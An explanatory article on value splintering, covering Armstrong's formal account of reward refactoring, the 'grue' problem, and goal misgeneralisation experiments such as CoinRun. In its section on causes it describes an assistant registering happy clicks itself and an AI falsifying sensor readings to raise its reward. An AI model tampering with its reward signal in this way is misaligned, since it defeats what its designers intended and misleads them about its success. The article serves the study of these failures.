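# Value splintering: how reward and value functions stop tracking the goal when training correlations break down

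## What value splintering is

Value splintering is the breakdown of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's goal when things that occurred together in training no longer do. For example, a system that learns to make people smile has a goal that works well enough while the people who smile are happy. If something can produce smiles without happiness, pursuing the same goal may no longer make people happy. The term comes from Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, but machine learning researchers and philosophers have studied much the same breakdown under other names.

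### Rewards, proxies and models

Suppose a company builds a chat assistant and hopes it will leave people happy. Their happiness is the intended goal, meaning what the designers or users want to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. Happiness is hard to use directly in training, so the company needs something it can count. Armstrong's 2021 post *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a simple case in which the person clicks a "happy" or "disappointed" button after each interaction. The system receives a reward of 1 for "happy" and 0 for "disappointed".

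The scoring rule is a reward function, which gives each situation or action a score for the agent (any system that chooses actions) to maximise. The click is a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of the intended goal because the two are correlated in training. "Training" means the situations where the designers specify the reward or the system learns it, and "deployment" means those where people later use the agent.

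Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial, error and reward, also uses a value function. The reward scores what happens at one moment. The value function is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a given state onwards if it keeps to a given way of acting, which the field calls a policy. In symbols,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s\right]$$

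where $s$ is the state, $\pi$ the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Halfway through a friendly conversation the assistant has earned nothing, since nobody has clicked yet. The state still has a high value, because conversations like that tend to end in a happy click.

Armstrong and his co-authors use "value function" more loosely, for any statement of what somebody values. The two kinds of function can fail separately. If an assistant misjudges how conversations will end, its value function in the reinforcement-learning sense is wrong, but its reward function measures happiness as well or as badly as before. Because the two meanings are easy to confuse, from here on "value function" has only the reinforcement-learning meaning, and "goal" stands for Armstrong's wider one.

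A feature is a property that an agent's model uses to describe situations, such as a colour, a smile or a sensor reading. A world-model consists of features, the situations the model covers, and the probabilities that link the features, such as the chance that a person who smiles will also click "happy". The choice of features depends on what the model is for. In the first of two 2026 posts titled *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong imagines a wandering doctor who classifies rocks as pretty or boring, or as in the way or not. An exploring geologist would have far more features for rocks and fewer for illnesses.

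According to Armstrong, goals such as "make money", "save lives" and "increase human happiness" refer to features in somebody's model (money, lives, happiness), and only through that model to the physical world. So when the model changes, a goal may no longer refer to anything definite, even though its wording is the same.

### Concepts as bundles

Most everyday words are labels for bundles of features that usually occur together. *Reward splintering for AI design* uses happiness as an example. Its features include a sense of well-being, a tendency to smile, certain chemicals in the brain, and the answer "I am happy" in surveys. Happy beings are also biological and have a continuous identity from one day to the next, but these features are so universal that nobody thinks to list them. Because all these features normally occur together, any one of them can serve as a sign of the rest.

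The features can still separate. A person with frozen face muscles can be happy and never smile. A trivial program can print "I am happy" forever. In the chat assistant's case, a smiling person may leave before the survey appears, and a bored one may click at random. If smiles and happy clicks coincided almost perfectly in training, we cannot tell from the data which one the reward was for. The difference matters only when they separate, because until then an agent that maximises one also maximises the other.

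*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, goes further and claims that all human concepts are collections of correlated features, except those that mathematics can formalise. The primer gives little argument for this strong claim. Value splintering needs only the weaker claim that the concepts people tend to put into goals, like happiness or harm, are collections of this kind.

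### The death example

The primer's main example is death. Before the twentieth century, according to the primer, people defined death as the stopping of the heart. When the heart stopped, the person also became permanently unresponsive and the brain began to decay. A stopped heart was the clearest of these signs and the easiest to check, so it could stand for all of them.

Designers in that world might train a police AI with the goal of catching people who kill. They reward it for arresting anyone who causes a death, using the definition current at the time, that a person is dead when their heart has stopped. This definition gives the right answer in every case in the police records. A definition based on permanent unresponsiveness or on the brain would have worked equally well, because all three agree in every recorded case.

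Then surgeons learn to transplant hearts. They remove the patient's heart while a machine keeps the blood moving, and they put in another. The patient recovers, but because the original heart has permanently stopped, the surgeon has killed the patient by the AI's rule. The AI arrests the surgeon and receives a reward for doing so.

The primer does not discuss the heart donor, who typically has a beating heart and a brain that has permanently stopped working. Under the old rule, the donor is alive until the surgeon removes the heart. The rule is therefore wrong about the recipient, who survives, and on the modern view it is also wrong about the donor, who was dead before the operation began.

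The AI still detects stopped hearts as accurately as before and still uses the reward function its designers wrote, so it has not malfunctioned. But a stopped heart no longer means that a person is permanently lost, and the designers relied on that link without writing it down. More records from the old world would not have helped, because the case that separates the rules did not exist there.

People responded to the same change by revising the concept. "Death" now generally means brain death, and "clinical death" keeps the older meaning. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition will have to change again if technology ever lets doctors rebuild a human brain. They see similar revisions everywhere, with parliaments spending much of their time clarifying legal concepts for new situations and dictionaries updating their entries.

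The police AI is a deliberately crude thought experiment, and a sensible designer today would add an exception for surgery. But a designer can only write exceptions for cases somebody has foreseen, and someone drafting the rule in 1850 would have had no reason to mention transplants.

### Four definitions

In March 2022 Armstrong and Gorman separated four ideas that they had until then grouped together:

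- *Model splintering* is what happens when features and concepts that work in one world-model break down on moving to another.
- *Value splintering*, also called *reward splintering*, is what happens when a reward function, goal or preference becomes invalid because of model splintering.
- *Concept extrapolation* means carrying a concept or feature over into a new world-model, so that it still applies there.
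- *Value extrapolation* is the same operation performed on a goal, a preference, a reward function or anything else that states what is valued.

Extrapolation is the remedy for splintering. In the death example, heart surgery splinters the concept of death. The police AI's reward depends on that concept, so the reward splinters too. Redefining death as brain death instead of a stopped heart is concept extrapolation, and it is also value extrapolation if the AI's goal uses the new definition.

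A concept can splinter without damaging a particular goal. Heart surgery can splinter the definition of death, but this doesn't change the reward of an AI that issues parking fines, because that reward doesn't depend on the definition. Some additions to a world-model also splinter nothing. If the chat assistant starts to track whether people were already in a good mood when they arrived, it will predict their clicks better, but it will have no new reason to doubt that clicks are what the reward is for.

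*Reward splintering for AI design* gives a good reason for values to have their own term, which is that splitting a concept can be harmless when the concept describes the world but do real damage when it prescribes a goal. People with anterograde amnesia, for example, cannot form new memories. A psychologist might decide that their happiness differs enough from other people's to deserve a separate word, which would only lengthen the vocabulary. If an AI with the goal of increasing happiness makes the same split, its goal no longer includes the happiness of people with amnesia, and the AI is free to sacrifice it to other ends.

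In the definition of value splintering, a reward function is "invalid" when high scores no longer mark what the designers wanted. The police AI's reward function is invalid in this sense, even though it still returns a score for every situation. Franklin and colleagues add that several ways to express the reward fit the labelled training data, and these may give different rewards in the real world. Armstrong's formal definition starts from those differences.

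Value splintering can result from small changes as well as large ones. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan asked whether the idea covers only new discoveries about how the world works, or also a trip to an unfamiliar place where things are slightly different. Armstrong replied that these lie on a continuum, with changes of ontology (the basic kinds of thing that a model contains) at one end, and that the formalism can capture even the smallest changes. This makes the concept very broad, and if every small novelty counts to some degree, the useful question about a given case is how badly the goal has splintered.

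### Two causes

According to the primer, a goal can become invalid when, for example, the environment or the agent's capabilities change.

In the death case, surgeons changed the environment for their own reasons, and the police AI had no part in it. A correlation can also break when the AI's own capabilities change. Suppose the chat assistant gains access to the survey software and can register happy clicks itself. The users and the buttons are the same as before, but a click no longer requires a happy person, or any person. The primer's example is an AI that falsifies the readings of the carbon dioxide sensors that determine its reward.

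The two causes have to be anticipated differently. Outside events can break a correlation whether or not that raises the agent's score, and the effect on its behaviour may be bad, trivial or nil. But an agent that can break a correlation itself has an incentive to do so wherever that raises its score.

"Environment" has to be read broadly here, because the primer's definition includes correlations that were present in the training set but never held in the wider world. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that learns to tell wolves from foxes using pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. The simplest difference between the pictures is white against green, so the program may learn that instead, in which case it will fail on a wolf in a meadow. The relevant change is the move from training to deployment, since the pictures were a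 poor sample of a world that stayed the same.

### How the term developed

In 2020 Armstrong introduced the broader term "model splintering" for a pattern he saw across AI safety research, in which a method looks safe within a simplified model of the world but turns out to be dangerously underdefined when the model widens. *Reward splintering for AI design*, online by August 2021, narrowed the idea to rewards. It defines reward splintering as the splintering of the labels that define a reward. The four definitions followed on 8 March 2022 and added "value splintering" alongside the older phrase. In June 2023 Armstrong and Gorman restated the material in the primer, with Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton as co-authors.

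By 2026 Armstrong was writing mostly about "value generalisation", the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor AI systems have met before. His account of the failure did not change with the name. The first *Value generalisation Theory of Change* post refers back to "model splintering" as the move to a new model, with new features, in which earlier goals may no longer be well defined. The second post, dated 31 August, still uses the term "model splinterings" (Armstrong, 2026). The newer term names the skill that would prevent the failure, so it is close in meaning to "value extrapolation". It is also the label for a research programme that aims to build that skill into AI systems.

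## A formal account of splintering

So far, a reward function has counted as invalid when high scores no longer indicate what the designers wanted. An agent can apply that test only if it already knows what they wanted. In 2020 Armstrong proposed a definition intended to work without this knowledge. Under this definition, a reward has splintered if reasonable ways of carrying it from an old model into a new one give conflicting results.

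### Models and refinements

Armstrong writes a model as

$$M=\{F,E,Q\}$$

where $F$ is the set of features, $E$ the set of situations that the model covers (Armstrong calls them environments), and $Q$ the probabilities that link the features. In a model of an ideal gas, $F$ contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. $E$ contains the ordinary conditions in which the ideal gas law works. $Q$ is the law itself, which gives the likely temperature to anyone who knows the other three quantities. In general $Q$ supplies terms of the form $Q(E_1\mid E_2)$, the probability that a situation belongs to the set $E_1$ given that it belongs to $E_2$.

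Prediction here includes inferring temperature from volume as well as forecasting the next moment. Armstrong defined it this broadly because he wanted one notation for any model an agent starts with or later adopts, even if the later model has different physics. The set $E$ specifies a model's limits, such as the extreme speeds at which Newtonian physics fails. Those limits have to be stated before one can ask what changes beyond them.

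A refinement $M^*=\{F^*,E^*,Q^*\}$ is a new model that covers at least the old situations and is better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map $q$ takes each situation in some part $E^*_0$ of the new model to the corresponding old situation. Every old situation must have at least one new counterpart, and it can have several because the new model may be finer-grained. Situations outside $E^*_0$ have no counterpart in the old model.

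To check that the new model is no worse than the old one, we translate its probabilities into the old terms:

$$Q^*_0(E_1\mid E_2)=Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1)\mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big)$$

Here $q^{-1}(E_1)$ is the set of all new situations that correspond to something in $E_1$. If $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$ on the old situations, $M^*$ is a refinement of $M$.

The gas laws give a simple example. The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law for differences between gases, so its model has an extra feature, the volume taken up by one mole of the molecules. "A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" now divides into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. The map $q$ discards the type of gas. Averaged over the gases, the new predictions are at least as accurate as the old ones, so the new model is a refinement.

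Starting with a probability for every possible world and updating on evidence may not show an agent when to re-examine its goal. Armstrong accepts that, in retrospect, we can always describe a change of model as this kind of update. But he points out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world, would go from classical to quantum physics without registering anything unusual, because it changes the probabilities of programs with every observation. If its goal were defined in terms of classical physics, this would be the time to re-examine the goal, but nothing in the algorithm would signal that.

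### Carrying the reward across

Let $R$ be a reward function on the old model. A refactoring of $R$ is a reward function $R^*$ on the new model that agrees with it wherever the two models overlap:

$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*))\quad\text{for every } e^*\in E^*_0$$

Each new situation that has an old counterpart gets that counterpart's score. The equation does not constrain the scores of other situations, so refactorings can assign them different scores.

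Armstrong's main example uses rubes and bleggs, two kinds of object that factory workers sort in *Disguised Queries*, a story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow. Bleggs also contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, both of which are useful to industry.

Suppose the old model has features only for colour and texture, and the reward is one point for each red object. The new model adds shape and glow. One point per red object is still a refactoring of the old reward, but so is one point per smooth object, per cube or per dark object, because a rube has all four properties and a blegg has none. Any weighted sum of the four also works if the weights add up to 1, and some of the weights can be negative. Armstrong gives this one:

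$$R_{\text{mix}}=\text{cube}+0.5\,\text{smooth}+0.5\,\text{dark}-\text{red}$$

A rube scores $1+0.5+0.5-1=1$ and a blegg scores 0, exactly as before. Objects that mix the properties show how odd this reward is.

| Object | One point per red object | One point per cube | $R_{\text{mix}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube (red smooth dark cube) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg (blue furred glowing egg) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
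| Blue smooth dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Red furred glowing egg | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An agent that has only seen rubes and bleggs has no data that favour one column over another. If it has settled on $R_{\text{mix}}$, it assigns a blue cube twice the reward of a rube and a red egg a negative reward.

The reward formula wrongly gives red a negative weight, but the agent's behaviour goes wrong only once red objects stop being cubes. Suppose the old correlations still hold, and the agent glimpses an object and can make out only that it is red. From $Q$ it infers that the object is almost certainly also a smooth, dark cube, so it expects a score of 1 and correctly treats the object as a rube.

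### When refactorings disagree

Armstrong first proposed that a refinement splinters a reward if the reward has two refactorings that disagree on some situation with non-zero probability. This works well in a factory that only ever handles rubes and bleggs. Blue cubes have probability zero there, so the new features for shape and glow don't splinter the reward. A finer colour scale doesn't splinter it either, even if some rubes turn out to be reddish purple and some bleggs bluish purple, because everyone can still tell rubes from bleggs.

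But the definition is far too sensitive. Adding one red, dark, *furred* cube to a world with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs makes "one point per red object" and "one point per smooth object" differ by a single point, which is enough to splinter the reward. Even adding an ordinary rube would splinter it. "One point per red object, except that one" matches the old reward on every old situation, so it is also a refactoring, but it disagrees with "one point per red object" once the new rube is there. By this definition, any new object would splinter every reward, and so would letting a few more seconds pass.

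So Armstrong restricted the comparison to *natural* refactorings, which have to meet three conditions:

- $R^*$ approximately matches the old reward on the old situations.
- $R^*$ has a simple definition in terms of the new features and the old reward.
- The new features themselves have simple definitions.

Under the full definition, a refinement splinters $R$ if $R$ has no natural refactoring, or if it has at least two that differ substantially. The reward that leaves out one particular rube needs an extra clause to single that rube out, so it no longer counts as natural. The rewards based on "red" and "smooth" are equally simple, so both still count. They differ substantially in a world with many furred red cubes, so the reward splinters there.

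The everyday concept of temperature has two natural successors. Armstrong told AXRP that the old idea of hot and cold days led both to the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and to the study of how heat feels. He suggested the ancient Greek elements as concepts with no successor, since nothing in modern physics really continues "air" and "fire". Filan objected that people still use both words and mostly agree on what they apply to. Both can be right, because whether a concept has a natural successor depends on which situations the new model covers. "Air" works well in a kitchen, but it is less clear whether the word applies to the gas around another planet.

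The formalism uses reward splintering to define splintering for features and then for models. A refinement splinters a feature if it splinters a reward given whenever that feature is present, and it splinters the model if it splinters at least one feature. Armstrong's example of a feature is total rest mass, which splinters in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity. The later verbal definitions go in the opposite order, starting with model splintering and treating value splintering as its result.

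### Why the training model has to be the starting point

Armstrong shows that when an agent's model changes many times, comparing each new model only with the one before it can miss splintering completely.

Suppose a trainer shows an agent red cubes and blue eggs, and gives it one point for each red cube. The agent's first model has a feature for colour but none for shape. The agent then moves to a wider world where colour and shape vary independently. It still has no feature for shape, so the only natural way to extend its reward is one point per red object. Later it acquires a feature for shape. The reward is not ambiguous relative to the model just before, which already gave one point to everything red, so neither step shows splintering.

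We can compare the final model directly with the first one. Every red object in training was a cube and every cube was red, so "one point per red object" and "one point per cube" fit the training data equally well and are equally simple. On a batch of ten red cubes, ten red eggs, ten blue cubes and ten blue eggs, both rewards total 20 points, but they give different scores to the red eggs and blue cubes, which make up half of the batch.

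The agent made its mistake at the first step, when it extended its reward to red eggs without being able to see that they were eggs. At the second step, it treated this extension as if it had come from the trainer. Natural refactorings, unlike refactorings in general, don't chain together without trouble. Armstrong concludes that the agent should look for splintering directly from a model of the training situations.

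In practice, the agent has to keep its training data, or enough of a record to redescribe old situations using features it acquires later. Suppose the agent in the factory learns to detect metals. If it can re-examine the training objects and finds palladium in all the rubes, palladium becomes another candidate for what the reward was about. An agent that had kept only the rule "one point per red object" could not have identified this candidate, which matters once some rubes contain vanadium.

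### A feature can splinter before the reward does

Armstrong's 2021 example of the chat assistant separates two events that are easily confused. At first, the assistant's model has a feature for the click but none for smiles. The assistant then acquires a feature for smiles, rechecks its training data, and finds that smiles match the reward almost perfectly.

Armstrong writes that the feature behind the reward has splintered at this point, because the reward might depend on the click, the smile, or some mixture of the two. The reward itself splinters only later, when the assistant encounters many cases in which a click occurs without a smile or a smile without a click.

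The 2021 example uses "splinter" more loosely than the 2020 formalism does. In the formalism, a feature splinters only if a reward for it would splinter, so the click would still be intact. In the 2021 example, a feature splinters if a second feature accounts for the same scores. The looser meaning gives an agent early warning, because the assistant can notice that two features explain its reward before it meets a case where the choice between them matters.

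A reward can also splinter when its features are clear. Armstrong imagines an AI that works as both police officer and social worker, and must enforce the law and make people happy. Some training cases include only a happiness survey and others only a law to enforce, and success in either kind earns a reward of 1. Then the AI meets someone whom it can make happy only by ignoring an offence. It can tell whether the person is happy and whether it has enforced the law, but its training doesn't determine how to trade one against the other.

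More knowledge can also reduce splintering. If this AI develops a feature for its programmers' approval, it may find that approval explains both kinds of training case, because the programmers approve of happy people and of law enforcement. The AI then has a single reward that also applies when the two conflict. But the fit doesn't show that the programmers meant to reward approval.

### Measuring the disagreement

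The 2021 account also turns splintering into a number. An agent has a set of candidate rewards $r$, which all fit its training data more or less well. Each has a weight

$$f(r)=\exp\big(-d(r,R)-c(r)\big)$$

where $d(r,R)$ is the distance between the candidate and the training rewards on the training data, and $c(r)$ is the candidate's complexity. Close fit and simplicity both raise the weight. Let $m(r)$ be the highest expected score on $r$ that any policy can reach. The measure of splintering is then

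$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r)\;-\;m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big)$$

The first term is the weighted total of the candidates' scores when each has its own optimal policy. The second is the highest score a single policy can get on the weighted mix of all the candidates. No policy can exceed a candidate's own best score, so the difference is never negative. It measures how much the agent loses by compromising among the candidates.

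Take two candidates with equal weights, each with a best possible score of 1. For simplicity the weights are normalised here, so that each is 0.5 and they add up to 1, which Armstrong's formula doesn't require. The first term is then $0.5\times1+0.5\times1=1$, and the result depends on what one policy can do:

- If one policy fully satisfies both candidates, the second term is also 1 and the measure is 0.
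- If the candidates exclude each other, so that a full score on one means nothing on the other, the best compromise earns 0.5 and the measure is 0.5.
- If the best compromise gets 0.9 of each, the measure is 0.1.

For the chat assistant, the measure stays near 0 as long as a friendly conversation produces both the smile and the click. It rises when the assistant has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

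The measure and the 2020 definition sometimes give different results. "One point per red object" and "one point per cube" disagree about red eggs, so by the definition the reward has splintered in any world with many red eggs. But an agent that chooses what to put in its bin can fill it with rubes and get the maximum score from both, so the measure is 0. Now suppose the bin holds ten objects and the factory has only red eggs and blue cubes left, with plenty of each. Each egg in the bin takes the place of a cube, so no policy can maximize both candidates and the measure is positive. The measure therefore excludes disagreements that the agent can avoid, which seems right for deciding when to worry. It also means that two candidates can start to conflict when only the agent's options change.

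The measure depends heavily on the weights. Suppose two candidates fit the data perfectly and exclude each other, but one has complexity 1 and the other 3. Their normalised weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the measure falls from 0.5 to 0.12. The candidates still conflict completely, and the measure is lower only because the agent has nearly dismissed the more complex one. Armstrong suggests that the agent should treat splintering as significant once the measure passes some threshold. If people wanted the more complex candidate, which is plausible for something like happiness, the measure could stay below the threshold when the warning is most needed.

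### Simplicity, naturalness and "grue"

Both the definition and the measure therefore depend on what counts as simple. Armstrong acknowledged in 2020 that his terms were vague, and the simple extension is sometimes clearly wrong. For example, one reader imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting machine should leave those two alone, which requires the kind of one-off exception that the definition excludes as unnatural.

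The deeper difficulty is an old one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone first examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we generalise from "green", we predict that an emerald first examined after that date will be green, but if we generalise from "grue", we predict that it will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from experience requires distinguishing predicates that we can project onto new cases from predicates that we cannot. The reward that leaves out one particular rube is like "grue", and the formal account relies on the word "natural" to make that distinction.

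Philosophers have not agreed on what is wrong with "grue". Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, considers whether the fault lies in its reference to a time, in the way its definition works, or in the unnaturalness of the property. The first two objections would apply equally to "green" for someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue before the date, green after), since that person would need a date to define "green". Goodman's answer was entrenchment, meaning that people have used "green" in many successful generalisations and "grue" in hardly any. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, put online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, argues that this is inadequate too. Entrenchment has a further drawback for an AI, because a feature the system has just created has no history of use.

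Filan raised the same objection on AXRP using the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows almost every day. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. This preference could be extended to new situations by saying that they always want it high, or that they want it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Because the blockchain keeps reaching new lengths, there is always a new situation in which the two extensions disagree, and no compromise is possible between wanting a high balance and a low one. Filan asked whether splintering therefore happens all the time.

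Armstrong agreed that it does. He added that the number of possible extensions is always huge and growing, but the number of useful and acceptable ones is not. If nothing relevant has changed, the agent should ignore a sudden reversal, just as scientists ignore "grue". This doesn't apply if there is evidence for the reversal, such as a stated plan to cash out on a certain date.

Filan then asked how anyone would write this into a program. One of several answers was that strange extensions cancel out. On this view, for every extension in which people suddenly stop valuing human life, there is another in which they value it twice as much, and the average of 0 and 2 is still 1. But a full reversal, from 1 to −1, must be balanced by an extension at 3, and nothing guarantees that the agent will give the two equal weight. The strange extensions cancel only if they are spread evenly around the ordinary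 one, which assumes that the ordinary one is the right centre.

Armstrong's other answers are stronger. Complexity counts against a reversal, though he said he did not want to rely on it too much. Human values generally do not flip for no reason, so it would be surprising if one did. People would also say, if asked, that they do not want their preferences to behave like that. And a programmer can add a rule against random reversals by hand, which Armstrong regards as a legitimate way to put human judgement into the system. I think this is the right reply, but it has a drawback.

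The definition was attractive because an agent could apply it without knowing what its designers wanted, but the agent now needs some of that knowledge to recognise which extensions are natural.

### Dependence on features

Simplicity also depends on the features the agent already has. Armstrong's post *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* compares features to a language. People keep the distinctions that matter in their own lives, so a cook distinguishes boning knives from filleting knives, while most other people group them together as kitchen knives. A thought that is short in the cook's language takes longer to express in everyone else's. Likewise, a reward that penalises unusual temperatures is a single term for an agent with the feature "divergence from standard temperature", and a longer formula for one that has only "temperature". Two agents with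 the same training data can therefore disagree about which refactorings are natural. Trained networks have their own bias towards simple rules, but a rule that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person.

Data from the new situations can narrow the choice. On AXRP, Armstrong described a task with images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, labelled "zero" if both are zeros and "one" if both are ones. People see the top digit and the bottom digit as the two features, but a program could equally well use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. If the program then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, so those become the features to distinguish. If it instead sees images that combine halves of different digits, other features matter.

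This helps with features that stay together, since there is no need to choose between them. It does not exclude the blockchain, whose length changes while everything else stays the same. Background features, which never varied in training, are a separate problem, and Armstrong proposed addressing it with rewards that also preserve them.

Another reader of the 2020 account objected that many systems fail in new situations without refining their models. An image classifier always takes in the same grid of pixels, so it could represent a wolf in a meadow before it was shown one. Its features do not change when the wolf appears, but its answer is still wrong. The formalism can treat this as a refinement that keeps the features and enlarges $E$, the set of situations, but someone has to decide that $E$ originally contained only wolves on snow and foxes on grass. If $E$ contains every possible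 picture from the start, there is no refinement and so, formally, no splintering.

### Splintering in degrees

Armstrong's general reply to the vagueness of his definition is that splintering comes in degrees. We can measure how far apart two refactorings are, instead of asking whether they are equal, and grade how natural each one is. This works well for rare oddities. One furred red cube among a billion rubes changes the total reward by about one part in a billion, so the reward splinters negligibly.

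Treating splintering as a matter of degree helps less with grue-like rewards. A reward that reverses when the blockchain reaches a certain length is as far from the ordinary reward as it could be, so distance alone would make the splintering severe. The splintering is mild only if the agent gives the strange reward a very low weight, which again requires a standard for which rewards are natural.

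Armstrong also developed a version of the formalism in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. His slides for the Topos Institute list its weak points, including that it does not integrate features or improvements to $Q$ well. These gaps are serious because splintering depends on which features the agent has, and a refinement has to be an improvement. On AXRP he said that the formalism may be too general, because it is easy to build toy examples in which a concept extends successfully and others in which it fails. He was satisfied that it could express any change of ontology, but he did not know whether it would be useful except as a tool for thinking, and he expected experiments to settle that question.

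## When the environment separates two goals that agreed in training

Armstrong's measure of splintering assumes an agent that weighs several candidate rewards against one another. Most trained systems don't do this. Training adjusts a neural network until it scores well, which produces a single policy. If several goals fit the training data equally well, the policy will behave as if it had one of them, or a mixture, and its behaviour in training won't reveal which. People find out when the environment changes and the goals begin to require different actions.

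### Goal misgeneralisation

Machine learning researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent after such a change but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They distinguish the reward function $R$ used to train the agent from a different reward function $R'$ that the agent appears to pursue afterwards.

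Let $J_E(\pi,R)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $E$ when $R$ does the scoring, and let $J^*_E(R)$ be the most that any policy could expect there. In training, the policy does well by both standards:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi,R)\approx J^*_{\text{train}}(R)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{train}}(\pi,R')\approx J^*_{\text{train}}(R')$$

In the new environment it does well only by $R'$:

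$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi,R')\approx J^*_{\text{new}}(R')\quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{new}}(\pi,R)\ll J^*_{\text{new}}(R)$$

These conditions are too easy to meet, because for any behaviour, even spinning in circles, we can invent an $R'$ that rewards exactly that behaviour. This is the "grue" problem again, and the definition needs to limit what counts as a goal.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. In the "agent" explanation, the policy pursues a reward function drawn from a list, where each function has a prior probability. In the "device" explanation, the policy follows a fixed rule for moving, without a goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are more probable, on average, under the "agent" explanation than under the "device" explanation.

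They checked this on a small grid where each possible goal was to reach one particular square. One policy reliably went to the square where the goal had been in training. Its path had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the "agent" explanation and 30 under the "device" explanation (lower means more probable), so it clearly counted as goal-directed. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. Its figures were 72 and 69, so the probability that it was an agent was about 7%. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers watch what a system does and judge whether some simple goal explains it.

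Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to systems that learn without reinforcement learning. They also required that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. They attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour fits the pursuit of that goal and not of another, even if the system doesn't represent a goal internally or want anything.

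An agent that misgeneralises its goal earns a low reward, unlike the police AI, which earned a high reward for arresting the surgeon because its reward function had become invalid. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function may still be valid, but the goal that the network learned from it has splintered. A correct reward function doesn't prevent this, because it can only improve the agent's behaviour in situations where somebody applies it.

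### Why learners settle on the simpler rule

When several rules fit the data, trained networks tend to settle on one that is easy for them to learn, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. The wolf and fox classifier from the 2023 primer is a standard kind of example. A program can tell white from green using little more than the average colour of the picture, but to tell a wolf from a fox it needs to recognise features such as muzzle shape and leg length in any pose. Both rules give the right answer on every training picture, but the program can learn the colour rule much earlier in training. Once it uses that rule, there are hardly any errors left to correct, so further training does little to teach it what a wolf looks like.

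Medical imaging has a more serious case. A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many hospital X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" already show the tube. The tube is usually much easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, and a program can score well by looking for the tube instead. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues found in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020) that a pneumothorax detector did much worse on patients without a drain. A detector would be most useful for these patients, since nobody has treated them yet.

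The same bias affects agents. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent favoured colour over shape, going to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to it.

It's hard to say whether the agent was wrong, because every line in training was yellow and every yellow thing was a line. This is the same kind of choice as the one between red eggs and blue cubes. The agent misgeneralised if the designers wanted lines and did well if they wanted yellow things, but the reward function was the same in both cases.

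Langosco and colleagues also expect learners to prefer proxies that are "denser" than the intended goal, meaning that they give feedback more often. One of their agents learned to hoard keys, although only opening chests earned a reward. They compare this with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced creatures that care about food and love.

Shah and colleagues point out that the goal a network learns depends on chance as well as simplicity, for example on the random values it starts with. Two networks with the same design and training data can learn different goals, though in Langosco and colleagues' experiments the results were consistent across training runs.

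### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program can generate unlimited new levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives the agent 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level.

In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the agent crossed new levels of this kind competently. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same score in every training level, and going right appears to have been easier to learn.

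The agent did not ignore the coin completely. An agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often it would miss a coin it couldn't see. The agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that, so it had apparently learned a little about coins, but not enough to stop and collect one.

"Go to the wall" also describes what the agent did as well as "go right" does. To tell the two apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time.

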